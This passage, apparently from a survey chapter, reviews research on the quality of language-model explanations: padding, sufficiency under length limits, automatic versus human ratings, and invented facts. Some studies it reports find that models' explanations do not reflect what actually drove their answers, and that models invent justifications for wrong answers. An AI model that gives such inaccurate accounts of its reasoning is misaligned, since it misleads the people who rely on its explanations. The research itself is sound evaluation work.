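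An explanation can also be padded and insufficient at once. In another of their examples, the premise is that a Latin celebration has brought many visitors and performers to a city, the hypothesis is that the city is completely devoid of people, and the label is contradiction. The output begins by stating that the city is devoid of people, which repeats the hypothesis as if it were true. It continues, "Now, let's look at the second example," and starts to recite the premise. Nowhere does it make the one necessary point, that visitors and performers are people. Cutting the old teacher from the previous explanation would leave a good one, but cutting the "second example" from this one would leave only the false restatement. (This output was not even a random draw, since a filter had picked it from eight candidates.)

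The procedure can miss padding. Annotators judge whether an explanation gives "too much" information only after deciding that it adds something new and relevant, so they never mark a long-winded restatement as too long. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that annotators rarely chose "too much", except for ECQA's human explanations. Measuring conciseness requires a separate question, as in Li and colleagues' evaluation.

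### How GPT-3's explanations scored

Wiegreffe and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with the examples they had written themselves. They collected three judgments on each of 250 explanations from every source and turned the annotators' replies into seven ratings. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as -1. For the amount of information, -1 means too little, 0 is best and 1 means too much. The extra rating, "generality", records whether annotators could judge the explanation's truth without seeing the item.

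| Quality | GPT-3, commonsense | CoS-E (human) | ECQA (human) | GPT-3, inference | e-SNLI (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.9 | -0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Factuality | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grammar | 1.0 | -0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| New information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Support for the label | 0.5 | -0.3 | 0.7 | -0.1 | 0.2 |
| Amount of information | -0.1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | -0.2 | -0.1 |
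| Acceptability | 0.5 | -0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-3's grammar is close to perfect, but it is weaker on the qualities that matter most in an explanation. An average of 0.1 for new information means that about 55% of the replies were "yes", so annotators called the explanation a restatement nearly half the time. On inference, an average of -0.1 for label support means that annotators found the explanation relevant to the answer slightly less than half the time.

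Some of the difference between the two tasks' label-support figures, 0.5 and -0.1, comes from the questionnaire. For commonsense questions, annotators rated support only after saying that the explanation added something, so restatements were excluded. For inference, they rated support for every explanation.

When GPT-3 would have answered an item correctly, its explanation more often repeated what was already stated. On commonsense questions, scores for new information averaged 0.0 for those items and 0.3 for the ones it would have got wrong. For inference, the averages were -0.1 and 0.2. This may be because easy questions leave little to add. For example, it is hard to explain why a bladder is empty after peeing without stating the obvious.

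All three annotators accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's greedy explanations for commonsense questions and 31.5% for inference. If two votes out of three are enough, these figures rise to 77.9% and 51.0%. For commonsense questions, an average acceptability of 0.5 means that about three replies in four were "yes". At that rate, three people answering independently would all say yes 42% of the time, close to the actual 46.3%. For inference, about half the replies were "yes", so independent answers would give 12.5%. The actual 31.5% therefore reflects much more real agreement about which explanations were good.

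The plausibility averages that Marasović and colleagues found, 51 for GPT-3 and 76 for human explanations, cover four datasets that differ a good deal.

| Dataset | GPT-3 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 72.7 | 79.8 |

GPT-3's high score on SBIC, the dataset of possibly offensive posts, comes from the harmless posts. The dataset explains every harmless post with the sentence "This post does not imply anything offensive", which models soon learn to copy. GPT-3 scored 92.7 on harmless posts and 52.6 on offensive ones. If only the offensive posts in SBIC count, the averages over the four datasets become 45.6 for GPT-3 and 72.6 for people. People also find the stock sentence almost completely convincing even though it only restates the label "not offensive", which shows a weakness of plausibility ratings.

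On e-SNLI, GPT-3's explanations scored 66.0 for neutral items, 43.8 for contradiction and 27.1 for entailment. Human explanations were also weakest on entailment, at 63.5. When the premise already contains the hypothesis in other words, an explanation can often do little more than repeat it.

Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) report a harsher result in *FLamE*, where they checked whether GPT-3's explanations were logically sound. They fine-tuned the model on 16 examples per label instead of prompting it, so the result is only indirect evidence about prompting. Even when GPT-3 had the correct e-SNLI label, only 45% of its explanations supported that label given the premise and hypothesis, although 95% used the right wording for it, such as "implies" for entailment or "not know" for neutral. The explanations usually showed some grasp of the premise but failed to connect it to the hypothesis. This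 condition had only 20 items, so the 45% could easily be off by 20 points in either direction, but the gap between 45% and 95% is too large to be sampling error.

### Ratings of outputs from a prompt without examples

In Li and colleagues' study, three annotators rated 200 items across the two tasks, scoring sufficiency and conciseness separately on a scale from 1 to 3. The prompts for OPT-13B were zero-shot, so the ratings below describe the explanations a plain language model writes without any examples in the prompt.

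| Quality | ECQA, OPT-13B | ECQA, human | e-SNLI, OPT-13B | e-SNLI, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2.88 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Factuality | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.21 | 2.93 |
| New information | 2.69 | 2.88 | 2.72 | 2.97 |
| Sufficiency | 2.02 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 2.79 |
| Conciseness | 1.73 | 2.60 | 1.23 | 2.88 |

GPT-3's main fault in the earlier study was restatement, whereas OPT-13B scored almost as well as people for new information. However, much of what OPT-13B added was irrelevant. Its conciseness score on e-SNLI was 1.23, close to the lowest possible score, which was given to explanations that only copied or repeated something.

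The sufficiency averages are harder to interpret. Annotators chose between "explaining by copying", "wrongly explaining" and "sufficiently describing the evidence", apparently scored 1, 2 and 3. On that scale, a wrong explanation scores higher than a copied one. An average of 2.02 could mean that nearly every explanation was wrong, or that half were copied and half were sufficient.

Li and colleagues also rated explanations that GPT-3 wrote from few-shot prompts for 100 ECQA items. These scored 2.58 for sufficiency and 2.33 for conciseness, well above OPT-13B's scores but below those of the human explanations in the larger sample. GPT-3 has 13 times as many parameters as OPT-13B and was also given examples, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

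### What causes the faults

Li and colleagues say single-pass explanations lack sufficiency and conciseness because of "prompt complexity and hallucination issues", but they don't test either cause. They never vary the length or complexity of the prompt while keeping the task the same. The e-SNLI prompts are more complicated than the ECQA ones, and the e-SNLI scores are lower, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that this proves little. Their conciseness question counts hallucination as a kind of irrelevant content, so to that extent hallucination describes the padding and can't also be its cause.

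They also suggest that prompting leaves all the work to a model that "starts from scratch". The model has to find the evidence, select from it, put it in order and stop at the right moment, all in one pass. It writes one token at a time and can't delete a sentence that turns out to be useless. This is plausible, and Li and colleagues got better ratings when a second model rewrote the output (a later section describes this method). But the second model was trained on human explanations, so the better ratings don't show that the single pass was the problem.

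The printed outputs more directly support another cause, that the model continues whatever pattern the prompt resembles. The e-SNLI prompts began, "Let's explain a natural language inference." A text that opens this way is probably a tutorial, and tutorials go on to a second example. The ECQA prompts introduced each item with "Question is" and "Answer is". In one item, the question was what feeling a first performance is likely to produce, and the answer was anxiety. OPT-13B gave a good explanation, that the performer isn't sure how the audience will react. It then wrote a new question, about the difference between a nervous performer and an anxious one, and began to answer it.

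Solved examples can also lead a model to pad its explanations. Asked to explain why there is always a risk of injury in baseball, GPT-3 repeated the question with the answer filled in, then added four parallel sentences denying that errors, happiness, sore muscles and fun are risks in baseball. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to the examples in the prompt. The human-written explanations in ECQA do dismiss wrong options this way, but the two examples printed with this output do not, so the attribution is likely but unconfirmed.

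The lack of a stopping rule probably matters at least as much. A model trained only to predict text ends its output where a document would end, and few documents consist of one explanatory sentence. In a few-shot prompt, the separator after each example shows where to stop, but a zero-shot prompt has no such marker. When OPT-13B was prompted to explain why a mother puts the last wrapped gift under the Christmas tree, its greedy output drifted into what looks like a forum reply, including "I'm not sure if you're being serious or not". Many outputs apparently hit a length limit, since the instructions told annotators to ignore an incomplete final sentence. Compared with those of a small model fine-tuned on the datasets' human explanations, OPT-13B's explanations were on average over 60% longer on ECQA and more than twice as long on e-SNLI.

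Failing to stop does not seem to be the whole problem, because shortening the output with BottleSum, a summarisation method that extracts parts of a text, did not solve it. Li and colleagues found that BottleSum cut the length of the ECQA explanations by about 40%, but conciseness hardly changed (1.73 to 1.75) and sufficiency fell from 2.02 to 1.57, so the method was evidently not removing the right parts. They report no test of simply keeping the first sentence.

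### Why automatic scores miss these faults

The usual automatic scores measure how similar an explanation is to one a person wrote for the same item, but they don't measure whether it gives a reason. *BLEU* counts how many of the explanation's words and short word sequences also occur in the human version. *BERTScore* represents each word as a vector that depends on its context and matches it with the most similar word in the other text, so synonyms get credit.

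A restatement can do well on both because human explanations also repeat words from the item. In the empty city example, the human explanation is "If the festivities brought many visitors and performers, it cannot be devoid of people." Suppose one model writes a restatement, "The city is not devoid of people", and another writes a real explanation, "Crowds came for the party, so somebody must be there." Four of the restatement's seven words occur in the human version, including the sequence "devoid of people", compared with two of the real explanation's ten.

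The e-SNLI results from Marasović and colleagues show how insensitive BERTScore can be. As before, dividing the average score by accuracy gives the average for correct answers, the only ones people rated.

| Model | BERTScore, correct answers only | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 200 million parameters | 90.0 | 16.7 |
| T5, 770 million | 90.3 | 32.7 |
| T5, 2.8 billion | 90.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 91.4 | 42.4 |

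Plausibility more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while BERTScore rises by less than 1.5 points. BERTScore still ranks the models in the right order. Marasović and colleagues chose it because an earlier comparison of ten such measures found that it had the highest correlation with human judgment, though still a weak one.

Padding is also hard to detect with BERTScore and BLEU. When Li and colleagues rewrote OPT-13B's ECQA explanations, the human rating for conciseness rose from 1.73 to 2.59, but BERTScore rose only from 84.4 to 85.0, and BLEU for single words fell from 14.3 to 13.1. On e-SNLI, BLEU rose from 17.0 to 21.0. They found that both measures matched human ratings well for grammar but clearly differed from them for sufficiency and conciseness.

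The problem gets worse as explanations move further from the format of the human ones. *Vichara* (2026) describes a system that predicts and explains the judgments of Indian appeal courts. Its structured explanations are unlike the reference texts in existing datasets, so the evaluation relies on legal experts, who rated 100 explanations for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked together. A comparison of the expert and automatic scores led to the same conclusion, that automatic measures don't fully capture quality.

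Another automatic test gives the explanation to a classifier and measures whether its accuracy improves. Dhaini and colleagues ran this test on e-SNLI explanations from four instruction-tuned models. Explanations from the best of the four, an OpenAI model, raised accuracy by 17 points when the prompt had examples and 19 when it had none. Human explanations raised it by 29. The gap doesn't necessarily show that model explanations leave something out, because a classifier can use an explanation in ways a reader can't. Zhou and colleagues replaced the nouns and verbs in GPT-3's explanations with random ones, which destroyed their meaning but kept phrases such as "not know". Their classifier changed its prediction on only 4.5% of e-SNLI items. The human explanations may have helped more only because their wording reveals the label more reliably. Li and colleagues note that e-SNLI's annotators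 tend to write "a paraphrase of" when the label is entailment.

### How far the raters agreed

Human ratings are the better evidence, but raters often disagree about the qualities they are rating. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, agreement on whether GPT-3's explanations provided new information had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09 for commonsense questions and -0.01 for inference, the latter no better than chance. Agreement on whether the explanations supported the label was 0.45 for commonsense questions but only 0.04 for inference.

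Alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree. For grammar on commonsense questions it was -0.01, because almost every reply was "yes" and a few "no" replies pulled it down. For new information, though, the replies were split nearly evenly, and annotators disagreed about which explanations had added something. For example, GPT-3's sentence about the man with the oven mitt, "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat", could be read as a general fact about cooking or as a rewording of the hypothesis. The average of 0.1 is therefore good evidence that many explanations came close to restating the item, but it doesn't show what proportion actually did.

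The questions were hard even for people trying to qualify for the work. In the first round of the entry test, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared 17 candidates' answers with their own, and the candidates scored between 5 and 14 out of 18. The median was 11, which later became the pass mark.

Agreement was higher for OPT-13B's outputs, with an alpha of 0.56 on ECQA and 0.62 on e-SNLI, probably because run-on explanations are easy to recognise. It was about 0.36 for the human explanations on both datasets. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, since Li and colleagues hired new annotators to redo the annotation whenever alpha fell below 0.3. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly replaced annotators whose removal substantially improved agreement. Marasović and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, and their lowest value was 0.12, for GPT-3's explanations on ECQA.

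Large gaps are still meaningful despite all this. The difference between 1.23 and 2.88 for conciseness on e-SNLI is more than 80% of the scale. But GPT-3's 0.1 and e-SNLI's 0.2 for new information are best treated as a tie.

### Current models

The worst of these faults came from models that had no training in following instructions, and recent studies mostly report good explanations. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts rated how well explanations matched the statutes that models had predicted for Indian legal cases. GPT-4, now an old model, averaged 3.91 out of 4. Llama-3.1-70B was less reliable. 38 of its explanations were rated 4 and 10 were rated 0, and some of the zeros were for cases where the model gave no explanation. Ratings of 1 and 2 were rare for every model.

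*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) audits the explanations that models gave for their verdicts as automated judges. Up to 98% of the explanations from GPT-4o and from QwQ, an open reasoning model, were high quality. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached 80% to 86%. Its explanations were often too general or didn't match the verdict. This mismatch is similar to what annotators found in GPT-3's explanations, which gave weak support for the label.

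Ratings like these can miss an omission, because an explanation that leaves out an important reason still reads well. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) avoided this problem by using refusals whose reasons a program can compute exactly. The refusals were made under seven sets of rules, such as those for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received the rules, a request and the refusal, and had to write a label-conditioned explanation of two to four sentences.

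In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation correctly gave the family's assets of more than $100,000 as a reason and cited the right regulation, but it omitted the home. A family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

To detect such omissions, let each reason $R_i$ be a smallest set of facts that is enough to cause the refusal, leaving aside what the person is asking for. Let $\Delta$ be the facts that the explanation cites and the person could change without asking for something else. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if they include at least one fact from every reason:

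$$\Delta \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The housing explanation has $\Delta = \{\text{assets}\}$, which misses the reason $\{\text{home}\}$. The test is lenient because an explanation passes if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't specify the change.

For refusals with several reasons, the five strongest models passed 92% to 99% of the time. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters passed 44% to 97%, and smaller ones 23% to 70%. Every group did worse as the number of reasons grew, and with four or more the strongest models averaged 84%. So current models still omit evidence, but mainly when there is a lot to include. SNLI and CommonsenseQA items rarely need more than one or two facts, so they would hardly show the problem.

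Arunkumar V also found that fixing the omissions brought back some padding. When the prompt asked for every rule behind the refusal, the pass rate rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%, and by at most 5 points for the strongest models. The small models' explanations then cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3. For ten of the eleven small models, a larger share of the cited facts were unrelated to any reason for the refusal. The limit of two to four sentences caused some of the original omissions, and a later section covers such limits.

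### Language models as judges

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly have a language model rate explanations. The ratings depend heavily on the question asked. Arunkumar V had three models each rate 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that passed the test from those that failed. In a random pair of one passing and one failing explanation, the passing one got the higher rating only 56% to 62% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

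The judges did much better when asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. A question about overall quality also worked fairly well, partly because it came straight after the question about the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna answered the quality question on its own, its accuracy fell from 94% to 89%. A judge that checks for a particular fault is therefore more useful than one that gives a general opinion. The ordered questions for human annotators are based on the same reasoning.

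Explicit rules make such a precise question possible, but sufficiency is harder to judge in ordinary legal writing. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compares language models with a legal expert on whether passages extracted from European Court of Human Rights cases were sufficient to support the outcome. The passages are highlights, not free-text explanations, but the judgment is similar. When the prompt included several of the expert's own assessments, most of the models reached only fair agreement with the expert, a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, and even that estimate is unreliable because the sample was only 30 documents. The expert's judgments were stable across different sets of passages from a document, while the models often disagreed about the same document.

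## How short an explanation can be and still suffice

Shortening an explanation can remove the reason along with the padding. Suppose a science question asks why a metal spoon left in hot soup feels hotter than a wooden one. "Heat travels through metal more easily than through wood, so more of it reaches your hand" explains the difference. "Metal spoons get hotter in soup" is less than half as long and stays on topic, but it leaves out the reason. Adding that cooks prefer wooden spoons and that some metal ones have plastic handles would also make the explanation worse, because the reader would have to search for the sentence that matters.

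### An experiment with length limits

In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) measured how much of an explanation a model can do without. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of 2,590 grade-school science questions with four options each. Because models are trained on much less Persian than English, they also ran the experiment on a Persian machine translation of the questions, which they checked by hand.

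Seven fairly cheap models wrote the explanations, with no solved examples mentioned in the set-up. For each question, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model picks an option and explains its choice, with no limit on length.
2. It writes the explanation again under nine word limits, which require cuts of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If the first version has 50 words, the 20% cut allows 40 words and the 90% cut allows five.
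3. A program replaces any option letter, and any word-for-word copy of an option, with a mask.
4. A much smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, reads the question, the options and the masked explanation, and gives each option a probability.

The small model is the *probe*. If $x$ is the question with its options, $y^*$ the correct answer and $e_v$ the explanation after a cut of $v$ per cent, the sufficiency score is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer:

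$$\text{sufficiency}(e_v) = p_{\text{probe}}(y^* \mid x, e_v).$$

The table shows the average scores, in per cent, for the full explanations. The accuracy figures are apparently also the probe's, since Zahedzadeh and Bahrak compare them with the probe's accuracy without an explanation.

| Who wrote the explanation | English accuracy | English sufficiency | Persian accuracy | Persian sufficiency |
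|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.2 | 80.7 | 47.9 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.2 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.2 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.8 | 86.8 | 79.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.8 | 85.7 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| Command R | 85.0 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.7 | 87.3 | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

Full explanations raised the probe's accuracy by 14 to 20 points in English and by 21 to 35 points in Persian. Accuracy and sufficiency fell as the length limits tightened, more steeply in Persian. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak plot the results for every limit, but they don't name a length at which explanations stop working. Their discussion gives figures only for the 90% cut.

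Those figures differ a lot between models. With English explanations from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, accuracy stayed above 84% after the 90% cut, so a tenth of the words kept at least about two thirds of the benefit. With explanations from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1, accuracy fell below 75%, less than four points above the result with no explanation. In Persian, explanations from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku held up best, with sufficiency above 66% after the same cut.

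Some of this difference may come from how well the models obeyed the limit. Only the prompt enforced it, and the study measures conciseness by the reduction in length that the prompt requested. A model that wrote twelve words when allowed five would therefore look unusually good at being brief.

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak also compared the meaning of each short version with that of the full one by turning both into vectors and measuring their similarity. Sufficiency could drop noticeably even when the similarity was 0.85 or higher, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Like BERTScore in the previous section, a similarity score can stay high when an explanation loses a reason but keeps its topic. The short spoon explanation, for example, is still about metal, heat and soup.

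### What the probe measures

The probe answered 71% of the English questions correctly without an explanation. For most questions, then, an empty explanation would have been "sufficient", so one can learn little about an explanation from a high score. *REV* (2022) describes two earlier measures that correct for this by subtracting a probe's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. Rationale quality measures accuracy against the correct answers, while leakage-adjusted simulatability measures it against the answers of the model that wrote the explanation.

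Subtraction works for the accuracy figures here but not for the sufficiency figures, because the baseline for sufficiency looks wrong. When the probe picks a wrong option, the correct option can have a probability of at most one half, since the one it picked is at least as probable. If the probe's accuracy is $a$, the average probability of the correct answer is therefore at most

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

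For Persian without explanations, $a$ is 0.479 and the maximum is 0.739. To reach the reported average of 0.728, the probe would have to be almost certain every time it was right, and split its probability almost evenly between the correct option and one other every time it was wrong. It seems more likely that the two baseline figures come from different calculations. This matters because two Persian scores, for Command R and Mistral Small 3.1, are below the baseline, although the paper reports that explanations improved both measures for all models. Taken literally, the figures mean that those explanations made the correct answer less probable while raising accuracy by more than 20 points.

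A second difficulty is *label leakage*, which *RORA* (2024) describes as an explanation restating or paraphrasing the answer, so that the probe can read off the answer without following any reasoning. The mask removes only exact copies. If the correct option is "Metal conducts heat better than wood", the program masks that sentence but leaves "wood is the poorer conductor". *RORA*'s more thorough method detects the words likely to give the answer away, generates extra training data with those words edited, and trains a probe on this data so that its prediction doesn't depend on them. A simpler remedy, leakage-adjusted simulatability, scores leaking and non-leaking explanations separately and averages the two groups' scores.

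Leakage probably matters more as explanations get shorter. A model limited to five words may well use them to state the conclusion, and a paraphrased conclusion is enough for the probe to succeed. Leakage could explain some of the accuracy that remained after the 90% cut, but the study has no test to distinguish it from reasoning that survived the cut.

The sufficiency score also depends on whether the model that wrote the explanation answered correctly. Each model explained the option it had picked, but the score uses the correct answer, so a clear explanation of a wrong choice gets a low score. This may explain some of the gap between English and Persian, since a model that misreads a Persian question will explain the wrong option however long its explanation is.

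The experiment is good evidence that a small model can answer a school science question with only a few words of help. It is weaker evidence about how much help people need, because a probe, like the classifiers in the previous section, can use hints that no reader would accept as a reason.

### Sufficiency for the output

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) applies a stricter test, whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's own answer. An earlier version was titled *Sufficiency is Relative*.

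The idea comes from highlights. A set of highlighted words is sufficient for the output if the model gives the same output on other inputs that contain those words. It's easy to construct such inputs, by keeping the highlighted words and varying the rest. A free-text explanation has no fixed place in the input, so there is nothing to hold still. Nguyen and colleagues get round this by having the model write the other inputs:

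1. The model receives the original input and gives its output.
2. It receives a second prompt and writes an explanation.
3. It receives a third prompt with the explanation, and writes alternative inputs that could have had that explanation.
4. It receives each alternative input with the original task prompt, and gives a new output.
5. A program compares the new outputs with the original one.

With $x$ for the original input, $e$ for the explanation, $y$ for a possible output and $x'$ for an alternative input, the explanation is sufficient if, for every $y$,

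$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid e)\, p(y \mid x').$$

The left side is the model's output distribution on the real input. The right side is its average output distribution over the inputs that fit the explanation, weighted by how likely each input is. The score, SCSuff (for "self-consistent sufficiency"), compares the two distributions using a measure from information theory. The closer they are, the more sufficient the explanation.

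The weights $p(x' \mid e)$ can determine whether an explanation is sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output is not constant given an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

Suppose a model has to say whether an animal can fly. Given the input "sparrow", it is certain to answer yes, and its explanation is "It is a bird." If the inputs are animals found in an English garden, the model says yes to every bird, so both sides of the equation are 1 and the explanation is sufficient. Now suppose the inputs are animals in a zoo where four in ten birds are penguins or ostriches, and the model correctly says that these can't fly. The right side drops to 0.6, and the same explanation is no longer sufficient.

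"It is a songbird" avoids the problem. As long as the model says yes to every songbird, its output is the same for every input that fits the explanation, so the choice of inputs makes no difference. The improved explanation is more precise but still has four words, so we can't tell from a word limit alone whether an explanation will be sufficient in this sense.

A sufficiency score depends on the distribution of inputs, so anyone who reports one has to say which distribution they used. Nguyen and colleagues use the model's own distribution, meaning the inputs to which it assigns high probability given the explanation. This makes the test easier to pass, because the model that wrote the explanation also determines which inputs fit it. If the model assigns high probability only to flying birds when given the word "bird", the alternative inputs will all be flying birds and the explanation will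 pass.

Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found the explanations "generally insufficient", and the scores were only weakly correlated with a model's size, its accuracy or the *entropy* (uncertainty) of its outputs. The final version is slightly more cautious than the abstract of *Sufficiency is Relative*, which reported no correlation with any of these. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that other measures of faithfulness do rise with model size, so the weak correlation may be particular to this kind of sufficiency.

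Some evidence supports SCSuff as a measure. Its results agreed with those of more targeted tests where both apply, such as planting a hint in a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The model's internal state at the last token also predicted the highest and lowest scores, which suggests that a developer could flag some insufficient explanations without generating alternative inputs.

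### Why the two results don't conflict

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak found that explanations often remain sufficient after heavy cuts, while Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations are mostly insufficient to begin with. Both can be right, because the two studies measure sufficiency differently. In the length experiment, the probe receives the question along with the explanation. Given "Can a sparrow fly?" and "It is a bird", it will predict yes, and the explanation gets a full score. SCSuff provides only "It is a bird", so the explanation has to contain everything about the sparrow that matters to the answer. The length experiment also scores explanations against the correct answer, while SCSuff uses the model's own answer.

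An explanation for a reader is closer to the first case, because the reader normally has the question in front of them and repeating it would be padding. But someone who wants to predict how the model will handle the next input needs the second kind of sufficiency, because "It is a bird" gives them the wrong idea of what the model will say about a penguin.

A bare "The answer is yes" would presumably pass the stricter test, so passing doesn't make an explanation good. An explanation that fails can still be useful, because it can narrow down a model's behaviour without determining it, much as "It is a bird" does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one model predict how another would answer related inputs, with and without the other model's explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested.

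Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers only slightly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so most of the added confidence was unjustified.

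### Choosing a length limit

Neither study gives a word limit that would suit every task, so it makes sense to test several limits on a small set of items. If the explanations are for people, people should judge them, and a probe should be used at most to rule out limits that are clearly too low. The test should record the explanations' actual lengths and include a condition with no explanation.

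Leaving out the items that the probe already gets right unaided also helps, since they can't show any benefit. With a probe like Qwen3 1.7B on ARC-Challenge, that removes 71% of the questions, so getting 100 useful items means starting with about 350. An accuracy of 80% on 100 items has a standard error of four points, so a test of this size would reveal a collapse like Llama 4 Scout's but not a loss of two or three points.

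Cutting explanations by a percentage is convenient in an experiment but awkward in use, because it ignores how much each item needs. A 90% cut leaves two words of a 20-word explanation and 20 words of a 200-word one. A fixed limit allows every item the same length, which can be too short for items with several reasons. For the refusals in the previous section, two to four sentences were enough for one reason but not always for four. A better instruction is to give each reason the answer depends on once, and nothing else. The length limit can then be a maximum, set by testing the items with the most reasons.

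An explanation meant to show what the model relied on has to be tested using the model's own output. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, and it is simple to run when the input has separate fields. They asked models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to match 100 invented clients with financial advisors and to name the three facts about each client that most influenced the choice. Each client profile had 18 fields. To score a fact, they kept its field, replaced the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]", and ran the model three times to see how often it still chose the same advisor.

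In 58.1% of responses on the advisor task, the model left out a fact that scored higher than the weakest of the three it named. On a second task, rating the risk of a prompt, the figure was only 8.9%, but those prompts contained three or four risky passages, so a list of three could leave out little. The order of the three facts matched their scores only roughly, with an average rank correlation of 0.354 for the advisors and 0.580 for the prompts.

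GPT-5.4's lists were better at the highest reasoning setting, where 40% of its responses about choosing an advisor left out a higher-scoring fact, compared with 76% with reasoning turned off. This differs somewhat from the result Nguyen and colleagues report for model size, since more reasoning doesn't make a model larger. Pawar and colleagues also score facts one at a time, although three weak facts might be sufficient together. For practitioners, the result still means that a list of three reasons can be too short or contain the wrong three, and that raising the limit only helps when the list is too short.

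## Invented facts in explanations

An explanation can be the right length and cover every necessary point but still be false. Factual errors take several forms, and each needs a different check.

Some explanations contradict the text they are about. In an example from Ye and Durrett, InstructGPT was asked for the nationality of the photographer behind the artwork for a single. The context describes the photographer, Yelena Yemchuk, as Ukrainian, but InstructGPT answered "Croatian" and explained that Yemchuk is a Croatian photographer. A reader can catch this mistake by rereading the context.

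Other explanations make false claims about the world. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale, who went to Bowdoin. A reader couldn't spot the error from the question alone and would have to look Hale up.

An explanation can also consist of true statements that don't support the answer. Ye and Durrett asked InstructGPT whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It correctly gave their birth years, 1835 and 1808, and then answered "George Atzerodt". The explanation is factual but not consistent, because the birth years show that Johnson was older.

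*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the term *intrinsic* for hallucinations that contradict the prompt and *extrinsic* for those that contradict the training data or the outside world. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, use "faithfulness hallucination" for any claim that contradicts a given document or can't be verified from it. Here "faithfulness" means agreement with a document. The next section covers a separate question, whether an explanation gives the model's own reasons.

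Ye and Durrett count an explanation as factual if the input supports it, even if it is false. Some of their inputs contain deliberately false sentences, including one that describes Tim Minchin as a President of the United States, and an explanation that repeated this would count as factual.

### Why a model gives a reason with or without evidence

The solved examples in the printed prompts contain no statement that an answer lacks a good reason, so a model that continues the pattern will give a reason whether or not it has evidence for one.

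Zhang and colleagues showed that models also invent facts when the prompt contains no examples. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, one on whether a number is prime, one on senators and their universities, and one on whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. Whenever the answer was wrong, a justification followed. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685, and 9677 is prime, so after answering "No", GPT-4 could only retract its answer or invent a justification.

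Similarly, if a label-conditioned prompt supplies a wrong answer, the model has to justify it even though no valid justification exists.

Models invent facts partly because of how they are trained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the training objectives would produce errors even if the training data contained none. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3 answered the same question three times and gave a different wrong date each time, although it had been instructed to answer only if it knew the date.

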